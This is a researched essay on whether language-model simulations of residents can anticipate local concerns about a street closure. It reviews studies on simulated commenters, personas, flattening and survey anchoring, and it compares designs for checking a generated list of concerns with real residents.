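Other comparisons also find simulated people too agreeable. *Synthetic Founders* (2025) compared interviews with real and simulated company founders. Many themes overlapped, but only the humans were sceptical of radical "moonshot" ideas. The simulated founders also raised concerns that no human interviewee had mentioned, such as that simulations would overlook people's experience of trauma.

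Model-written answers can also leave out ordinary concerns. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared human and model-written answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The typical model answer covered four themes and the typical human answer covered one, so any single model answer looked more thorough. But the model answers were more alike than the human ones, and only 11.1% of them asked for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the human answers. Deletion still appeared in some model answers, which is enough for a list of candidate concerns but doesn't show that models can estimate how common each concern is.

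### Whose concerns the models raise

A simulated claim can address the same point as a real one but take the other side, so Spangher and colleagues calculated how often simulated and real claims about the same point agreed. Four of the five models agreed most often with government commenters, while GPT-5 agreed most often with industry. Four agreed least often with trade unions, and Llama 3.1 8B agreed least often with expert organisations. GPT-5's agreement rate varied least between groups, from 61% with unions to 68% with industry. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with unions only 26% of the time. When real commenters addressed the same point, they agreed with one another 75% of the time.

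Part of the explanation is that three quarters of unions' claims are about safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims, and the models tended to take the other side on safety, health and the environment. But other human commenters often disagree with unions too. When Spangher and colleagues compared union claims with claims that people had made about other rules from the same agency, 14% of pairs agreed, compared with 23 to 36% for every other group. They think the models mostly take the position of the median commenter.

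Taking the wrong side is less serious in a list of concerns than in a poll. If a simulated company complains that a safety check is too burdensome, a union official reading the entry can easily reply that the check is not strict enough. However, the scoring does not count opposing claims as matches. Counting them would raise the share of GPT-5's claims that matched a real claim from about 15% to 21% across all the rules combined.

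In Spangher and colleagues' study, the models missed most of what every group said. Once the researchers allowed for which groups had commented on which rules, each group's share of the matched claims was within a few per cent of what chance would give. This doesn't quite support their conclusion, which singles out unions, advocates and individuals as groups whose claims models rarely make.

Personas changed which side the model took much more than what it talked about, which is a more worrying finding for anyone who wants to simulate a neighbourhood. Claims written in the persona of a given group matched that group's real claims 1.04 to 1.15 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 1.03 to 1.07 times for other groups. A model playing a trade union was thus hardly better at finding the unions' real concerns than a model playing a law firm.

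If that held for Chapel Street, making Joan 74 and arthritic would do little to reveal elderly patients' real concerns. But each persona in DOCKETBench was a few lines about a type of commenter and was used once per rule, and Spangher and colleagues say that more elaborate methods might do better. Nobody has shown that details such as Joan's taxi help to find real concerns.

### Broad topics and specific points

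Measured recall depends heavily on how closely a simulated concern has to match a real one to count. The clearest evidence comes from a study of moot courts, where lawyers rehearse a hearing in front of people who play the judges and interrupt with questions. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had language models play the nine justices of the US Supreme Court, using cases argued in the first half of 2024.

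The researchers randomly chose 30 sections of transcript, each beginning with a lawyer's opening statement, and had GPT-4o list the legal issues that came up in the real hearing. They then gave the opening statement to eight simulators, some of which were plain models with instructions and some of which could search the case files. Each simulator responded three times as each of the nine justices, for a total of 27 attempts per section. Another model checked which of the real issues these attempts had covered.

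Zhang and colleagues measured coverage in two ways. Under the broad measure, an issue counted as covered if a question touched any part of it, and five of the eight simulators covered more than 60% of the issues. Under the narrow measure, the questions had to address every part of the issue, and the best simulator covered 41%.

In one of their examples, the issue was whether decisions by the appeals office of the US tax authority are formal and binding, or informal with no future legal effect. A simulated justice asked why a certain part of such a decision could not be appealed. The question was in the same area of law, so it passed the broad test. But it was about which court had jurisdiction, and a lawyer who had prepared an answer to it might still have had nothing to say about whether the decision was binding.

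Planners face the same choice when they score their own lists. A generous marker would accept "Access to the clinic may become harder" as a match for Joan's point about having nowhere to sit. A broad match like this still helps a planner decide whom to telephone and what to ask about, but a planner who wants to change the drawing needs to know about the missing seat.

This probably explains much of the gap between DOCKETBench and a far more favourable result from PayPal. In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) describe a system that reads the documents behind a product or policy change, creates relevant personas and simulates their reactions in a series of posts and replies. They tested it on 16 real changes for which they could find an account of the public's response at the time. According to the four models used as judges, the simulation anticipated 67% to 90% of the public's concerns.

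The judges all scored the same simulated reactions, so the 23-point gap between the lowest and highest figures comes from the judges alone. The real concerns came from press-level accounts, which tend to record the loudest and most general complaints. Khedar and colleagues acknowledge that this raises recall. They did not calculate precision, so nobody knows how many of the simulated concerns the public never raised.

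The models' training data may also have included accounts of some of these episodes. Given only the decision's title, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the real outcome from five options 84% of the time on the larger set of 50 cases from which the 16 came. Perhaps the outcomes were easy to guess, but the model may have drawn on accounts of the public's reaction instead of predicting it, and no such accounts exist for a street closure that hasn't happened yet.

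Khedar and colleagues also tested whether reading the simulated reaction helped a model predict what happened to each change. They decided beforehand that an average gain of six percentage points would count as success, so they reported the actual gain of 5.5 points as a failure. GPT-5.2, which did badly from the title alone, gained 20 points, while Opus did slightly worse with the simulated reaction.

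### Sounding like a resident

A simulated objection can be convincing even if nobody would actually make it. In DOCKETBench, the models' style and manner of arguing matched those of real commenters 65 to 82% of the time, far more often than their claims did. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained models on transcripts from school boards, city councils and appeal courts, and found that people often struggled to tell simulated excerpts from real ones.

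Zhang and colleagues measured realism and coverage on the same eight simulators, and some ranked very differently on the two measures. GPT-4o with plain instructions ranked third for realism, as judged by human readers, but last for covering the real legal issues. gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, also with plain instructions, ranked seventh for realism and first for coverage. Planners who choose the simulator that sounds most like their residents could easily end up with the one that covers the fewest of their concerns.

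### From federal rules to Chapel Street

DOCKETBench covers only federal rules. Many of those who comment on such rules are companies, associations and lawyers responding to a legal text, and they are not much like the residents of a street. Spangher and colleagues suspect that the text is part of the problem, because its section numbers and defined terms push a model towards the language of the lawyers and officials who write such documents. They did not test this. If they are right, a model given a plain description of some planters and a school gate might produce fewer procedural complaints and more of what people really say.

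There is also reason to expect the opposite. A federal rule applies across a whole country, and a model will have read a great deal about Medicare or aircraft maintenance, but probably nothing about the Saturday market. A model is least able to guess concerns that depend on local knowledge, and a local plan raises more of these.

Researchers do not seem to have run the equivalent test on a local plan by comparing a model's list of concerns with residents' own comments. The closest available evidence is more limited.

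In *'Simulacrum of Stories'* (2024), qualitative researchers asked a model questions from their own studies and found that its answers often resembled what their interviewees had said. One researcher, who had studied care homes for older people, recognised in the model's answers the residents' complaint that they had no control over their routines. The researchers judged the resemblance from their knowledge of the interviews and did not count matches. They still had serious reservations about using models as participants.

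In impact assessment, *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) used simulated stakeholders to suggest harms that an AI system might cause. It warns that the method may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or marginalised people's experience, and recommends it only as a way to start human discussion. It leaves a comparison with workshops of affected people to future work. In planning, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) tested models on attitudes to affordable housing, and argues that researchers should validate a simulation for the particular claim they want it to support.

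It is hard to say how bad the 18% precision in DOCKETBench is without knowing how a second group of real people commenting on the same rules would have scored. They would have made many points that the first group had not, so their precision would also have been well below 100%. Spangher and colleagues measured how often real commenters agree with one another, but not how often one group repeats another's claims.

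An unmatched concern may still be valid, because so few people comment that a real problem can go unmentioned by everyone it affects. If nobody on Chapel Street mentions ambulances, the council can still phone the ambulance service to ask whether its vehicles will fit past the planters. Concerns that neither the model nor the first few residents raised are much harder to deal with. A council that has not yet consulted has no full record to compare its list with, so it can only estimate what is missing.

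Newer models may well do better, because GPT-5 dates from 2025 and Spangher and colleagues ran it on a setting that limits how much it reasons before answering. But under plain instructions, GPT-5 had lower precision and recall than the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so a stronger model did not reliably produce a better list in their tests. More reasoning might reduce the number of vague procedural complaints, but it would not supply local knowledge.

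## Can a simulation tell who holds a concern, and how many?

Even with a complete list of concerns about Chapel Street, the council would want to know which residents shared each one, and how many. Councillors will ask whether most people oppose the closure and whether older residents mind it more than parents do. A simulation seems to answer both questions, because anyone can count the personas who objected.

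Researchers check a simulation's counts against surveys that real people have already answered. A simulation can get the overall percentage right but the differences between groups wrong. It can also get both right but make the members of each group far too alike, so a good test checks all three.

### 640 simulated Koreans

Jang and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean university KAIST, used 640 personas, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region. Each persona also had an occupation, a household and a short life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, taken from two national surveys of 2,800 and 3,008 people. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol for their main results and repeated the survey on five other models.

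| Position | GPT-6-sol personas | Lowest and highest of six models | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment even if growth slows | 90% | 69–100% | 68% |
| Use stricter penalties before voluntary efforts | 43% | 1–43% | 54% |
| Prepare for floods and heatwaves before expanding renewables | 97% | 81–100% | 70% |
| Support renewable technology before recycling technology | 12% | 12–71% | 51% |
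| Promote flexible work before raising parental-leave pay | 100% | 80–100% | 61% |
| Expand childcare before improving the curriculum | 79% | 43–92% | 58% |
| Give families tax breaks before cash | 11% | 2–11% | 56% |
| Relax income limits on housing loans before reserving more homes for families | 98% | 16–100% | 53% |

GPT-6-sol's personas missed the real figure by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. Even the most accurately simulated group had an average error of 21 points, and the least accurate had 40.

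The housing results make it especially hard to justify putting a simulated percentage in a report. When the same personas answered the same question, support was 16% on one model and 100% on another. A planner could not have avoided this by picking the best model, because no model was best on every question. Qwen-3.8-flash was within one percentage point of the real figure on protecting the environment but 37 points off on housing.

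Adding personas would not help either. In a poll of 640 randomly chosen Koreans, chance alone would rarely shift the result by more than four points. The personas' errors come from the model, so 64,000 personas would mostly repeat them. A random sample of 100 real residents, if they all replied, would usually come within ten points of the truth.

Jang and colleagues also measured how much the persona descriptions affected accuracy. With no persona, GPT-6-sol was 41 points from the survey results, averaged by question. Telling it to answer as a Korean citizen reduced the gap to 39, and adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. With the full life story, the gap was 31. On this evidence, including Joan's career as a school cook would not make a count of people like her more accurate, though it may make her more vivid.

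### Who is for and who is against

Jang and colleagues tested whether simulated personas could show which groups were keener than others, which might be useful to a planner even if the overall figure was poor. They compared pairs of groups, such as men and women or younger and older people, and checked whether the personas differed in the same direction as the real respondents. The personas did slightly worse than chance, matching the real direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, reversing it in 51 and tying in the other ten. Small differences in the human survey could be noise, but even where real groups differed by more than five points, the personas reversed the direction 19 times and matched it 14 times.

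For example, 32% of simulated people aged 60 or over preferred stricter environmental penalties to voluntary efforts, the lowest share of any age group. In the real survey, 53% of people that age did, compared with 49% of those aged 19 to 29. Anyone reading the simulated results would have concluded that older Koreans needed the most persuading to accept stricter penalties.

The personas within each group were also far more alike than real people are. Jang and colleagues gave them three of the environmental questions in their original form, where respondents pick a first and second choice from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same two options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

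### Flattening

Flattening is the loss of differences between members of a group when a model plays them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, studied it in written answers, which resemble consultation comments more than survey choices do. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States from 16 groups, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision, and had four models answer the same open questions while posing as members of those groups. The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. In 100 answers to a question, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of five possible positions.

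When asked what it is like to be non-binary in America, the models often wrote about others ignoring a person's pronouns. A real participant said their own situation was complicated because they used both "he" and "they".

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training, which rewards a language model for predicting the most likely text and so favors typical answers over less typical ones. Planners can raise a setting called temperature, which makes word choice more random, but GPT-4's answers became incoherent before they were as varied as people's.

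People outside a group also write much of the text that names it. Wang and colleagues found that models playing non-binary people or people with impaired vision often sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Such imitation adds to a moral objection to speaking for a group at all. It also produces a poor list of concerns, since a simulated blind resident of Chapel Street might talk about blindness and miss a real blind resident's concern about buses.

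These models date from 2023, but newer ones have the same fault. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026) used choices that 1,991 Chileans, 843 French people and 434 Brazilians made between policy proposals. For each person, they told a model the person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale, then showed it the same 20 pairs of proposals. They used the choices to draw a map on which people with similar preferences are close together. In the main comparisons, the variance of the simulated people's positions on this map was 0.4% to 10.5% of the real people's.

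Some of this was unavoidable, because a model given only three facts about someone has little to vary. But the models also did badly at the simpler task of predicting each person's choice. On one set of Chilean choices held back for testing, they were right 53 to 61% of the time. A rule that ignored the person and picked the generally more popular proposal was right 68% of the time.

Planners may not need demographic personas if they want a wide range of concerns rather than an accurate picture of the town's residents. Wang and colleagues prompted models with personality types, star signs and random personal details, such as owning a cat named George. For each model, at least one of these produced a range of answers at least as wide as race, gender or age did.

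### Letting them discuss it

Simulated citizens might start with unrealistic opinions and correct them by hearing one another's arguments. Jang and colleagues tested this by having groups of six agents, split evenly on a question, discuss it for three rounds. The transcripts looked promising because agents answered one another's points, and 41 to 50% of agents, depending on the model, had changed sides by the end.

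In a second version, called a sealed monologue, each agent spoke for three rounds but saw only its own earlier words. Between 39 and 44% still changed sides. In five of the six models, the groups' average final positions differed between the two versions by less than half an agent out of six. Most of the movement that looked like persuasion therefore happened even when agents couldn't hear each other. Hearing other agents did have some effect on individual groups, mostly on the one question that divided GPT-6-sol's personas fairly evenly.

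When Jang and colleagues added one line to the first-round instructions restating the agent's side, the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides fell from about half to 1% or less. Discussions in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others for respect and for giving reasons, so a planner could not tell from a transcript's quality whether any agent had been open to persuasion.

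### The Shin-Kori reactors

Jang and colleagues compared a simulated discussion with a real one, the 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll, which asked South Koreans whether to resume or halt the construction of two nuclear reactors. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a panel of citizens, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. The organisers had released individual records from the first survey, so the researchers could build 498 agents from real respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments, then discussed them in groups of six.

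The percentages below are the shares in favour of resuming construction, among those who chose a side:

| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
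| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel favoured the reactors throughout, but all six simulated panels ended up against them, wherever they had started. Every model could name the real outcome when asked directly. Giving the plant a fictional name, to stop recall of that outcome from interfering, brought no model more than two points closer to the real result.

The models were partly successful at reproducing differences between groups. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models ranked them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. Unlike the 640 personas' profiles, these agents' profiles included the party they supported, which probably helped on a question as political as nuclear power. The models' percentages for each group were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

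Jang and colleagues also varied the apparent source of an argument. When they gave no source for an opposing argument, 75% of GPT-6-sol agents switched to its side. The figure fell to 34% when they attributed the same words to an expert and to 18% when they attributed them to another participant, but rose to 93% when the words appeared to be the agent's own. Real people may also discount what strangers tell them, but they are unlikely to change their minds because someone has attributed an opposing argument to them.

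The test put the models at a disadvantage in some ways. The real session lasted three days, with expert presentations, moderators and time for questions, while the agents got a few hundred characters of summary and three short turns each. The steady percentages also obscure a large change in the real panel, where the undecided share fell from 36% at the first survey to 3% at the last. A longer simulation might come closer, but so far there is no reason to treat a simulated meeting as a forecast. If opposition to the planters fades in the third round, the council can't conclude that its arguments will win residents over.

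Jang and colleagues still see more promise in using agents to surface arguments, though they could not test this directly. Their GPT-6-sol agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first turn and 4.1 over the whole discussion, and three quarters gave reasons for both sides. Precision was poor in DOCKETBench, however, so real people may give only some of those reasons.

### When the average is right

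The most relevant test for planners concerns affordable housing. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* compares eight models with 843 Americans who rated, from 1 to 4, their support for a development two miles from their home and for one an eighth of a mile away. The respondents' support was 0.465 points lower for the closer development, and the drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters. The researchers tested whether simulated owners and renters would differ by the same amount.

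Qwen 2.5 14B came close, with a difference of 0.242. None of the other seven models met the researchers' standard for a match. In the Llama 3.1 8B simulation, renters minded more than owners, and in the Mistral 7B simulation, people were slightly keener on the development when it was nearby.

Qwen's result looks much less impressive when broken down by party. The figures show how much further support fell among owners than among renters:

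| | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 |

Qwen reproduced almost none of the difference among Republicans and exaggerated it among independents, so the two errors partly cancelled out in the average. A council that checked only the average would have trusted the model and been badly wrong about Republican homeowners.

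The average also depended on the order of the questions. Qwen's difference between owners and renters works out at about 0.43 when the distant development came first and 0.06 when the nearby one came first. Among real people, the order made no clear difference.

The simulated answers also varied much less than real people's. Within groups such as Republican renters, Qwen's answers typically had about a tenth of the variance. With Phi-4, another of the eight models, all 80 simulated members of a group gave the same answer in at least half of the combinations of group and question. These were small, openly available models, and the strongest current ones would probably do better. But errors could cancel out in any model's results, as they did here, so matching one average in a test does not show that the figures behind it are right.

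*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (Hung, Midha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in conjoint experiments, which ask people to choose between packages of features. On Chapel Street, one package might be an all-day closure with a bench, and the other a school-hours closure without one. Researchers use the choices to work out how much each feature matters and what people will trade for it. Hung and colleagues repeated six published experiments, on subjects including housing and immigration, with five models.

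In every case, the models reproduced how often people chose each separate feature. They often predicted correctly whether a feature made a package more or less attractive, but not by how much. They were less reliable on subgroups and on which whole packages people preferred, and no model came near the researchers' standard for predicting individual choices. Results also varied more between models than chance would explain. The original experiments were published and widely cited, so the models may have been trained on text about them. Hung and colleagues therefore treat even the good results as an upper limit.

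### What a few words can change

Survey firms have long known that wording affects answers, but the effects on simulated people can be very large. When Fuentes-Jofre and Candia swapped the order of the two proposals in each pair, 12 to 31% of the models' choices changed.

The instructions had given each person's left–right position as a bare number. For one model, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also added a note that the lowest number meant extreme left and the highest meant extreme right. This changed 28% of its choices in Chile, 21% in France and 22% in Brazil. Without the note, the model got Chile's political divisions roughly backwards, with a correlation of −0.44 between the simulated and real differences between left and right. With the note, the correlation was +0.41.

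A planner could easily leave out that note, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake. Even with the note included, the model's agreement with individual Chileans rose by only four points and the simulated Chileans became even more alike, so they were still not good stand-ins for real people.

### Where simulation does better

Language models can predict the average results of experiments well. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, *Nature*, 2026). The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Correlations stayed high for experiments published after the model's training data ended, so the accuracy did not come simply from results in that data.

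A high correlation shows that a model can tell large effects from small ones, but not that it predicts their sizes correctly. Predictions that doubled every effect would still correlate perfectly, and GPT-4's predictions were systematically too large. Effects that depend on circumstances are also harder to predict. In a replication of 154 psychology experiments by Cui and colleagues, which *The AI interviewer* describes, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. A council might reasonably ask a model whether limiting the closure to school hours would win more support than adding a bench, but it should not expect to learn how much more support, or which residents it would come from.

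The best results for individuals come from giving the model much more information about them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, covering their life stories and their views on society. The participants also answered surveys and repeated them two weeks later. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's answers to questions it had not seen them answer:

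| What the model knew, or the comparison used | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People don't answer every question the same way when asked again two weeks later, so 72.8% is a strong result. The usual kind of persona, built from demographics, was only about a point better than assigning everyone the same answer.

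Using interviews and surveys together also reduced flattening. The standard deviation of the simulated answers, a measure of their spread, rose from 70% of the real one with demographics alone to 87%. The simulations still exaggerated the effects in five experiments, but by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 with demographics alone. The extra information did not make predictions more accurate in games played for real money.

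This approach requires interviewing real people first, and a council that can persuade hundreds of residents to give a two-hour interview could ask them about Chapel Street directly. Park and colleagues, who paid participants $60 each, recommend the method when many later studies can use the same interviews. A city might keep a panel of interviewed residents for years and consult simulated versions of them on small matters. But residents who never come to meetings may not sign up for long interviews either. Nobody has yet tested whether a general interview can predict someone's view of a particular street.

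The most favourable evidence on differences between groups comes from a company that sells simulations. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on published survey results from about 40 European countries. Given the real national result for a question, the model predicts how each group will differ from it. On familiar kinds of opinion survey, it correctly predicted the direction of the larger group differences 84% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, given the same national results, did about as well, and a simple statistical model scored 77%.

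This is far better than the 49 out of 110 in Korea. The surveys and countries differ, but having the national result probably explains much of the improvement. A model given a national figure of 61% in favour only has to judge which groups are a little above or below it. Jang and colleagues' personas often all gave the same answer, so they showed no differences between groups. Imam's predictions were also only modestly better than assuming that every group matched the national average. On recent opinion surveys, 6.5% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match a group's real results, compared with 7.2% under that assumption.

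Imam, who founded the company, also tried the model on a planned metro closure. A conventional estimate of how passengers respond to delays implied that 9.3% of those affected would change their behaviour. When given that estimate, the model predicted 11.8%, with more change among people under 40. Without it, the model predicted 45%, and the length of the delay made hardly any difference. The closure has not happened yet, so no one knows which figure is closest. But the model could not produce a sensible starting figure itself, and the council does not have one for Chapel Street.

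### What to leave off the list

The council's list of candidate concerns should therefore include no percentages. It should also leave out counts such as "18 of 30 simulated residents", because readers will convert them to percentages. The council shouldn't rank the concerns by how many personas raised them, since the ranking depends on the same counts. It could instead arrange them by the part of the plan they relate to.

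Group labels need more care, because the council has good reason to record which persona raised each concern. That record doesn't support a finding such as "older residents are worried about the walk to the clinic", because no older resident has expressed that worry. The council can keep the record in its working file and describe the circumstances on the list instead, as in "The walk from the planters may be too far for someone with bad knees." A patient or a receptionist at the clinic can say whether that is true without speaking for everyone over 70.

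Residents may hold a concern that no persona raises, even if the council runs hundreds of personas. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, 100% of GPT-6-sol's simulated Koreans preferred flexible work to higher parental-leave pay, while 39% of real people preferred the pay. A planner who relied on the personas would have concluded that almost nobody preferred the pay.

Simulated answers may still be useful alongside real ones. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, Van Loon and Kanopka consider them unreliable as substitutes for people and instead study ways to combine them with human data. Combining them still requires a survey. If councillors want to know how many residents oppose the closure, the council will have to survey a random sample, and it can use the list of concerns to help write the questions.

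## How can residents check the list without being steered by it?

The council could now post its list through every door on Chapel Street and ask residents to tick the concerns they share. Many ticks would come back, but the council could not tell which came from people who were already worried, which from people who had never thought about the matter until they read about it, and which from the few who will tick almost anything. It would also hear little about problems missing from the list, because people given a list mostly respond to what is on it.

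Anchoring occurs when a list or answer people have already seen draws their own answers toward it. Survey researchers have measured it for decades by asking two comparable groups different versions of a question and comparing the answers.

### Choosing from what is offered

*The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser on what people most want in a job. One group answered in their own words. The other chose from a card with five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. All but 1% of the people with the card picked something on it. Nearly 60% of the people without the card gave an answer that wasn't on it, such as pleasant work or good conditions. Of those who saw the card, 17.2% chose advancement,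 while only 1.8% of the others mentioned promotion.

Schuman and Presser tried again with options based on what people had said in their own words, in case the first card had been badly written. The new options still covered only 58% of the open answers. The council is in a worse position, since a language model wrote its list before anyone had asked a resident.

Leaving a space for "anything else" does not solve the problem. After the 2008 US presidential election, pollsters asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* compares voters who heard five options, and were free to name another, with voters who heard none:

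| | Heard five options | Heard no options |
|---|---|---|
| Named the economy | 58% | 35% |
| Named an issue outside the five | 8% | 43% |

It isn't obvious which column is closer to the truth. Some people may have voted on the economy and not thought to say so, and Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that answers to a well-made closed question are sometimes more valid than answers to an open one. A list can remind people of real concerns as well as suggest false ones.

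Drug trials have the same difficulty, because doctors must rely on participants to report side effects such as nausea. Cochrane's *Questioning clinical trial participants about their health* reviews 33 studies that compared ways of asking, mostly an open question such as "how have you been feeling?" and a checklist of symptoms. Checklists produced many more reports. In the studies that allowed the comparison, the share of participants who reported at least one problem was 12% to 64% as large with the open question as with the checklist. Six studies suggested that the open question brought out the more serious or bothersome problems, and that many of the extra problems reported on the checklist were milder. But people sometimes didn't mention even severe symptoms until someone questioned them in more detail. Cochrane suggests using both methods.

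A checklist also picks up problems that the drug did not cause. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects reported by patients* points out that headaches are so common that someone asked about them is likely to say yes, whatever pill they took. Similarly, "Traffic will move to other streets" is a common concern about road closures. Most residents will confirm it, and the council will learn nothing about Mill Road from their answers.

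### Agreeing with what is said

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which researchers call acquiescence. Schuman and Presser asked one group whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and asked another group about the reverse statement. In the first group, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame, but only 43.2% of the second group disagreed that social conditions were. The two shares would be equal if the wording made no difference.

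Pew Research Center reports that people with less education and less information about a subject are more inclined to agree with statements, and that an interviewer's presence makes the tendency stronger. Having a council officer read the list aloud on the doorstep is therefore a poor way to check it. Pew prefers to offer a choice between two statements. For Chapel Street, these might be "Taxis could still get close enough to the clinic" and "Taxis would have to stop too far from the clinic".

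People will give opinions even on things they cannot know about. Kalton and Schuman report that 30% of people expressed a view when interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. Offering "no opinion" as an answer reduced this to 10% or less. Other researchers got a similar result with an issue they had made up. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* argues that studies which ask people whether they agree with false statements overstate how many believe them.

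This is a bigger problem for a simulated list than for an ordinary questionnaire, because many of the entries may be baseless. At the precision Spangher and colleagues measured on federal rules, most entries would match nothing real people had said, yet every entry would still get some automatic ticks.

### What examples do to memory

Examples can also make people forget. In *Self-paced part-list cuing*, Wallner and Bäuml (2021) showed students 24 unrelated nouns and, a few minutes later, asked them to recall 12 of them. Some students got the other 12 words as prompts before they began. Others could call up the same prompts whenever they liked during the two minutes allowed, and a third group got no prompts:

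| Prompts | Words recalled, first experiment | Words recalled, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 52% |
| At the start | 37% | 42% |
| When the student chose | 47% | 52% |

In the first experiment, students who could choose waited about 50 seconds on average before asking for the prompts. By then, they had probably recalled most of what they were going to. The late prompts did no measurable harm, but they did not help either.

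Psychologists disagree about why early prompts interfere. In their review *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing*, Lehmer and Bäuml (2018) describe three explanations. The prompts may keep coming to mind and block the other words, the mind may suppress those words, or the prompts may disrupt the order in which a person would have searched their memory. If the third is right, a resident about to go through her Tuesday in order, from the school run to the clinic to the shops, might lose her place if she first had to read about parking.

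Prompts can hinder recall of nouns learned a few minutes earlier, but residents would be drawing on years of living on a street. Lehmer and Bäuml report that when people had learned the words 48 hours earlier, seeing some of them helped people recall the rest, perhaps by bringing back the setting in which they had learned them. A list might therefore help a resident remember a bad winter three years ago. The council doesn't need to know whether the list would help or hinder recall, because it can ask residents for their own concerns first and show the list afterwards.

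Lehmer and Bäuml also describe how people who recall things together remember more than any one of them would alone, but less than the same number of people would if they worked separately and pooled their answers. So residents should write down their concerns before a meeting rather than call them out during it.

### What AI suggestions do to people's ideas

Recent experiments with language models suggest the same thing. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to come up with arguments for a health claim, such as the claim that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other half had to write three ideas of their own before they could use it.

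People who began alone produced an average of 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for those who began with the model. The study was small, so this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.063), and the rule about writing three ideas first may explain some of it. Two other differences were clearer. The ideas of people who began alone overlapped less with the model's, and these people felt a stronger sense of authorship, scoring 5.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale. One participant who began with the model found it "difficult to think of something more creative than AI".

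Suggestions can steer even people who judge them carefully. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people wrote with an assistant whose suggestions favored particular opinions. They accepted only the ideas they agreed with, but the ideas they could judge were limited to those it presented. Likewise, a resident could assess every entry on the council's list honestly and carefully and still spend the whole evening on subjects the council chose.

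Suggestions can change opinions too. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions while an assistant offered slanted completions. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The questions included the death penalty and votes for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, so people already had views on at least some of them. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found a similar shift among 2,004 people who saw mock search results with an AI summary. Summaries at the top of the page moved attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

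A list of concerns contains only objections by design, so residents who read 60 things that could go wrong with the planters may like the scheme less. Any survey of support for the closure should therefore use people who have not seen the list.

Suggestions also make people's ideas more alike. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), ideas became less diverse when the model made suggestions or led the work. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) attributes the loss of variety in an earlier experiment to everyone having received similar ideas. When the researchers gave writers different story ideas, this loss was no longer inevitable. The council could similarly give each resident a different dozen of its 60 entries. But only a fifth of the residents would then see any one entry, so the only person who knows it is true might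 never read it.

### Four ways to run the check

The council has at least four designs to choose from, and it can combine them:

| Design | What residents do |
|---|---|
| List first | Read the list, respond to each entry, then add anything missing |
| Own concerns first | Write down their concerns and hand them in, then read the list |
| Two groups | One group reads the list, while the other answers an open question and never sees it |
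| Seeded list | Respond to a list that includes a few plausible entries the council knows to be false |

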